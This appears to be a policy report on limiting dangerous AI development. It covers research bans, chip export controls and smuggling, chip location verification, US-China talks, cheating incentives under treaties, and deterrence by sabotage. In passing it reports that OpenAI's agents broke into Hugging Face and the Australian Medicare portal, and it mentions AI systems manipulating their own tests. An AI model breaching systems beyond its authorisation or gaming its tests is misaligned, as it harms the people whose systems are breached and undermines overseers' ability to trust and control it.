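Imitation saves less compute when the student has to be good at many things or is much smaller than its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 71.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions. A student model with nearly as many parameters as R1 uses at any one time scored 62.1 per cent, while the smallest student scored 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI concludes that imitation probably cuts the compute needed severalfold, but not by enough to close a tenfold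 gap. Developers can also keep their best models from the public, which stops imitators from using them as teachers.

All three routes start from an existing model, usually one trained at a large site. An authority that prevented the first dangerous training run would therefore block all three, but algorithmic progress could continue even if no dangerous model existed.

### Why large sites may still matter

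The most capable systems still use the most compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the leading developers' effective compute grows fifteenfold (3 × 5), while a hidden site with a fixed number of chips gains only threefold. Efficiency gains therefore help the hidden site match the leaders' past systems but not catch up with their current ones.

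That is reassuring if the danger depends on being ahead, as it may in an arms race. It is much less reassuring for a model that could help design a pathogen, because that model would be just as dangerous if others had better ones. The argument also assumes that the leaders keep growing. They would under Belfield's plan, but the draft treaty would freeze them, and a hidden site could then catch up and overtake them.

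Defenders gain from cheaper AI too, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. How much defenders benefit depends on how quickly they act, and a large software company can act much faster than a local clinic.

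Delay gives slower defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. A rule that delayed the spread of a dangerous capability by a year would be useful even if the capability eventually spread, provided that defenders used the year to prepare. Delaying a model that nobody could control would help only if researchers solved the control problem in time.

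### Restricting the research itself

As algorithms improve, limits on chips delay dangerous AI by less time, so the draft treaty would also ban some AI research. A June 2026 paper by Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to check compliance with such a ban. It leaves open exactly what the ban should forbid.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
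|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little to see |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must be sure they see all the code |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what users ask models to do | No effect on undeclared chips |
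| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being developed or leaking | States can probably steal them |

Many of the listed measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a 1951 law lets the US government block publication of sensitive patent applications. Other precedents are weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere, but none has ever done so. Lie detectors are also on the list, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

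Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work are the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks are the best way to monitor declared organisations. Reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods looks especially useful, because a group might discover a better algorithm on a few undeclared chips but would want a large declared site to exploit it. Inspectors at that site could recognise the method as new.

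Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would lengthen the 2.1 years in the example above to 21. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would slow progress by less than nine-tenths.

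The main technical objection is that useful research can require very little computing power. Developers worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that without registering it. Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters, which are easier to detect.

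Automating AI research weakens the scheme further, because whistleblowers, interviews and stings all depend on people. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this problem is close. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest challenge, especially once AI systems can do the research. The research ban therefore still depends on finding small sites, even though it is meant to make finding them less important.

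Scher also acknowledges sceptics' warning that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate science or persecute opponents. Officials would have to predict where a line of research might lead, which even specialists do badly. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not open classified programmes to inspectors.

Barnett's main argument for acting early is that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A government that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has been published. This supports restricting the most dangerous findings before they spread, but leaves open how much research to restrict. The case for a broad ban comes largely from MIRI, which also produced the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. If the rate is instead threefold a year, governments would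 have more time to try milder measures, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and better security for unpublished methods.

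## Have export controls kept AI chips where they were meant to go?

No treaty limits AI development, and US export controls on chips are the nearest thing yet to a worldwide control on AI. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to control who gets advanced AI chips by requiring a government licence to send them to China. The requirement still applies when someone resells the chips abroad. The Commerce Department used the same legal powers to cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

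### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. BIS says the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to keep China from buying advanced chips and from making its own. The table combines the histories in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and adds later changes.

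| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips sent to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips covered, and Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
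| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Looser |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries | Tighter |

The 2024 memory controls targeted China's own chip industry, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.

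The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a worldwide system. It would have sorted all countries into tiers and restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The narrower system that remained requires a licence to sell chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies there with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party involved is preapproved,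 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A licence requirement restricts exports only as much as the officials who grant licences choose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 sales to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, they might have outnumbered those that smugglers are thought to have brought in since 2024.

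### How many chips reached China illegally?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time.

The estimate blends two calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that about a quarter of all diversion has come to light, though the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. This calculation gives 530,000 H100-equivalents.

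The other estimate starts with the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. Allowing for buyers who did not use these sellers, it gives 700,000 chips. The two results are close, but both depend partly on the same journalists' reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

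The sellers' side of the calculation follows a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures, which CNAS called patchy and probably unreliable, implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

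| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were new and powerful. Both figures build on the CNAS work, so the three estimates in the table are not independent.

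Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although it does not show what was shipped.

### The cases and the agency behind them

Two cases account for most of the documented chips. In 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send restricted chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. The indictment describes $2.5 billion in servers sold to an intermediary and traces $510 million worth of them to China in April and May 2025. Other cases in Epoch AI's database are far smaller. In the case against a company called Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have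 reached China.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. According to the New York Times, the handover followed a call from Nvidia's lawyers to the agents, while a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American goods, until 23 November 2026. Lau and colleagues write that the listing came after weeks of scandal over Nvidia's ties to the company.

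*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes much of BIS's difficulty in enforcing the rules to its small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year. That is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case alone, and the agency also has to police many other kinds of goods.

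Avellar and Grunewald therefore look for checks that need few government staff. Under one proposal, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A data centre can spare a few chips; one American supercomputing centre already replaces about nine in every 2,000 each year because of faults.

A small sample would expose a large loss. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, about 63 per cent were still in place. The chance that ten random requests would all land on chips the company could produce is:

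0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

So ten requests would have had a 99 per cent chance of revealing a problem. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, which it does not have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better information on customers, the US government cannot know how China is using American computing power.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips, apparently legally, by renting time on them in other countries. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

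Nobody has published a firm figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the upper limit at about 9 million H100-equivalents, the amount available to rent worldwide out of roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. Chinese companies can have rented only part of that, but even a tenth would exceed Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling.

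The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶. A single site under the limit could therefore train smaller models but not frontier ones.

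Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Online shops and social networks can keep renting chips for the systems that recommend products and posts.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule appears to regulate a service, while the underlying statute covers exports. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The agency now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice and will surprise companies that relied on it.

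### How far behind is China?

The controls have left China with a small share of the world's AI hardware. By Epoch AI's count, companies in China had legally imported or bought from domestic makers about 1.12 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips and dividing by the world total gives:

(1.12 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 9 per cent

With the low and high smuggling estimates, the share is 7 or 13 per cent. Rented chips in other countries would raise it.

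Chinese factories have not made up the difference. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents include about 220,000 from imported H20s, so China's own production can account for at most 900,000 over several years. For comparison, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons for the shortfall. American controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them. Export controls directly cause only the first problem. They may even help Chinese companies fix the second, since developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have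 to make the local ones work.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by roughly four to ten months. China has a tenth of the hardware that the United States has. Supporters of the controls can point out that China has not caught up, while sceptics can answer that the gap is small given the difference in hardware.

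Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the training compute, is a good example for the sceptics. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an elevenfold disadvantage should have cost Moonshot more than two years:

log 11 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.2 years

Something else must have closed most of the gap, perhaps Moonshot's better methods or data, or its imitation of American models. Scarce chips therefore delay a follower much less than one would expect from the raw numbers, at least while there is a leader to follow.

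China's best models trail those of the United States by four to ten months, so export controls can't have delayed them by more than that unless China would otherwise be ahead. Differences in money, experience and software probably explain some of the lag. But developers need many more chips for experiments and for serving millions of customers than for training one model, and the controls may have hurt Chinese companies more in those areas than tests of their best models can show.

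### Measuring where a chip is

Much of the smuggling problem comes from not knowing where chips go after a sale. A chip could report its position by satellite navigation, but those signals are easy to fake and hard to receive inside a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead recommends estimating a chip's location from a signal's travel time.

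A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip answers with a code that only it can produce, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the greatest possible distance is:

round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2 = 100 km per millisecond

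Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, nearly 2,000 kilometres from the closest part of China. A chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in southern China, but it could also be in Singapore. The slow answer doesn't show which, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500.

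Signals can travel faster than they do in fibre, but never faster than light in a vacuum. Using that speed raises the limit to 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, which no signal can beat. It also makes the test less useful, and IAPS expects that more than half of the chips whose owners report their location truthfully might then fail it. Placing landmarks closer to the chips would reduce this problem.

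The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot track a shipment. A chip that has disappeared will not respond, and a determined state could interfere with the timing. The method also does not show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every test.

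Nvidia has built a version of this technology into software called Fleet Intelligence, which was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neocloud" customers (specialised providers of AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. The software can track chips for government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The new requirement does not cover every buyer, and Nvidia could drop it.

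The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

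On 3 December congressional negotiators removed the last obstacle to attaching the bill to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill, which was not yet law, would let the Commerce Department accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the final rules could be much weaker than regular signal checks.

Negotiators also agreed to attach two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking machines. If talks with the allies failed, Washington would impose the limits on their companies itself. The Dutch government has a lot to lose, because ASML, a Dutch maker of these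 machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### China's counter-lever

After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 chip in July 2025, China imposed its own restrictions on importing it. A threat to withhold chips puts less pressure on a government that is willing to refuse them.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the list is final, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

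These controls would hurt American developers far less than the chip rules hurt Chinese ones, because the leading models are American. They could matter more to countries that build on Chinese technology. If Beijing applied them strictly to new open-weight models, they would also slow the spread of capable models. The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but the exemptions suggest that it does not intend to apply the controls that strictly.

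### Denial without consent

Export controls have limited how many AI chips China gets but have done poorly at keeping them out. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate losing 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity to smugglers, but an authority enforcing the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could not. Even at Epoch AI's low estimate, the smuggled chips amount to 290,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for 29 sites of 10,000, each of which could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

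The smuggling figures are a poor guide to how many chips would leak under a treaty, however, because China does not help enforce the current controls. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to ban that trade, register the chips and admit inspectors, which could make leakage much smaller. Leakage could also be much larger if the government signed and then cheated, because a state can use its customs service, intelligence agencies and chip factories to hide violations, while most of the known smugglers were traders seeking profit.

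The controls also have not tested whether the United States would accept limits on itself, because they restrict what others may buy and leave American companies free to train models of any size.

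## Would rival states accept limits, and what could stop one that broke them?

A worldwide limit on AI development would need the consent of both the United States and China, or a way to compel whichever refused. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back is rational for a government only if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too.

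### When cheating pays

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) studies this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It models rival states trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. Each state first decides how much to supervise its own AI industry beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement, race openly, or cheat while pretending to comply. No state can directly observe whether the others are complying.

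According to the model, restraint between rivals starts with domestic oversight, because a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove that they are keeping to a limit. The United States would struggle to meet this condition today, since METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only at the company's invitation. Sytsma and Moon therefore want governments to treat registries of computing power, licences, site audits and incident reports as part of national security.

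Whether two rival states can limit AI development depends on the one with more to lose from opening its AI industry to monitoring. The other could reduce those losses by offering technical help or sharing a monitoring system. But even governments that would all prefer limits can fail to achieve them, because none wants to open its industry while it doubts that the others will.

Timing causes a further difficulty, which a simple example can show. The numbers are invented and do not come from RAND. Cheating does not pay if:

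chance of detection × penalty > expected gain

Suppose that reaching AGI first by cheating is worth 100 units to a government. Its rivals have an even chance of detecting the violation, which takes them six months. From then until AGI arrives, they impose sanctions that cost the government 10 units a month. If AGI is three years away, the expected penalty is:

0.5 × 10 × (36 − 6) = 150

This is more than 100, so the government has no reason to cheat. As AGI gets closer, fewer months remain for sanctions.

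| Months until AGI | Months of sanctions if detected | Expected penalty with a 50% chance of detection | Expected penalty with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30 | 150 | 270 |
| 24 | 18 | 90 | 162 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 54 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 50% chance of detection, cheating becomes worthwhile when fewer than 26 months remain before AGI is expected. Even certain detection would stop deterring it at 16 months, so better inspections would postpone the problem by at most ten months. Because the incentive to cheat depends on when governments believe AGI will arrive, news of a breakthrough could undermine an agreement before anyone had broken it.

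As a remedy, RAND proposes penalties that take effect after AGI arrives but are set up early, while ordinary sanctions can still back them up. A violator might, for example, lose its share of profits or computing power that the parties held in common. In the earlier example, a post-AGI penalty of 150 units would add 75 to the expected penalty and keep the agreement intact until about a year before AGI. But a government that had won the race might be too powerful for anyone to penalize.

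Fear of a shared disaster also deters cheating, but only partly. Suppose the government thinks its secret project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost it 1,000 units. The expected gain falls from 100 to:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the agreement then lasts until 15 months before AGI instead of 26. If the government puts the risk at 10 per cent, the project is not worth pursuing even without a penalty.

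Leaders' beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as inspectors' ability to detect violations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people who expect violations are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They believe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that any government that understood this would want to join a ban and help enforce it. That follows if leaders come to share their estimate, but Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, plainly does not share it.

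Wagman, who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants governments to agree on warning signs while AGI is still some way off. These could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or becoming better at manipulating their own tests. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of work would slow or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims only to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

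Slowing development early would help, because penalties would still have time to work. But the leading country would probably reach the warning signs first. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic might already count as one, so an agreement to slow down at those signs could have slowed American companies in 2026 while Chinese ones continued. Washington would be unlikely to accept that without strong evidence that Beijing would stop at the same point.

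### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks about AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

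Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the results include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls AI "super intelligence", and neither version limits what anyone may build.

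The channel could still be valuable in a case like OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. If an American AI agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would do that, and investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line.

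Trump soon made clear that he did not see the dialogue as a step towards restraint. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later he ruled out working with China to develop AI, because it would mean "giving a lot of secrets" to a rival, and again argued against restrictions on AI. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* adds that in a poll published that month, 44 per cent of his supporters said they would prefer a pause in AI development if one were possible.

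Trump believes the United States leads in AI by at least a year. A government that expects to win has less reason to accept limits, although Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence also makes him more willing to talk. But Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

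Officials then gave different accounts of the meeting. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

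The military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, what a human would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement could let one officer approve a whole operation, or it could require a commander to confirm every strike. The closest precedent is narrower but clearer. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands.

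Trump has spoken both for and against limits. At the summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes his view that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that will find it hard to accept a limit late in the race.

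These talks could make an accidental conflict less likely, and they give officials some practice discussing AI with each other. The talks have produced no limits on training, no inspections and no penalties. Trump expects to meet Xi next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Chips, trade and sanctions

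If governments agreed on limits, a country that broke them would probably face economic penalties first. These make cheating more expensive but do not stop the forbidden work.

A country that lost its supply of foreign chips would fall behind only gradually, because the chips it already had would keep running. A site with 100,000 H100s would lose about 450 a year at the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald report for an American supercomputing centre, and it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Belfield's proposed import ban would therefore work best against countries that have few chips when the ban starts.

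Financial pressure can work even without formal sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky, and many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists. An AI agency could publish similar lists for chip sellers and cloud companies to act on. This would put much more pressure on a small country that needs foreign suppliers than on one that makes its own chips and controls its own banks.

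The United States and China can also hurt each other economically. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments at the September 2026 summit. The leaders there extended a trade truce by two months and pledged to reduce tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, according to CBS News. A government that wanted such a truce to last would have a reason to overlook a suspected violation of AI limits, especially if the evidence was disputed.

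### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage could deprive a violator of the advantage it hoped to gain. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the great powers from racing to build more powerful AI, even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former Google CEO, and Wang is Meta's chief AI officer.

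The argument is that a rush to superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the developer keeps control of it. Losing control would put everyone at risk, while keeping it might give the developer weapons that overturn the nuclear balance, such as a way to locate every hidden submarine and missile launcher, or a defence that stops any missile fired in return. Rivals who expect either outcome have a strong reason to disable the project first. They could secretly hack it to degrade the training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre.

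Since every great power knows this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, governments would announce in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

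Relying on threats has advantages. No government has to trust another or submit to a court, and today's largest data centres are easy to spot and hard to protect. Unlike sanctions, a successful attack would also work when little time remains.

Detection is the plan's main weakness. Mutual assured destruction requires a country to respond to a nuclear attack, which is obvious, whereas MAIM requires it to respond to progress inside a rival's computers. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to establish that the company's research had accelerated, and Chinese intelligence would have to discover such things without the company's cooperation. A country that acted too early might attack a harmless commercial project, but if it waited too long, copies of the finished model might already be elsewhere. Even a well-timed attack might only delay a training run, because developers save checkpoints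 from which they can resume.

An attack could also start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND calls the theory compelling but would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience than have great powers threaten to attack each other. Root (2026), also at RAND, starts *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Threats of sabotage may therefore be realistic even if they aren't desirable.

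In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon challenges the premise that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. Fearon argues that AGI will not end the great powers' vulnerability to one another's nuclear weapons. If so, a country that falls behind would still have its nuclear deterrent and much less reason to risk war over a data centre. Fearon worries more that AGI could spread weapons of mass destruction to many more people, which threats between great powers would do little to prevent.

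*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Rivals would then gain less by attacking it, and so be less tempted to try. Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made the Cold War more stable in the same way. But this conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. If both countries protected theirs well, neither could stop the other by sabotage.

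The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues partly answers this criticism, because announced responses and a view into data centres should make mistakes less likely. They also argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the military competition, so governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They may well be right. But a government that opened its data centres so that a rival could judge whether to attack them would already have accepted much of what an inspection treaty requires, and it could demand inspections of the rival in return.

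### Force as a last resort

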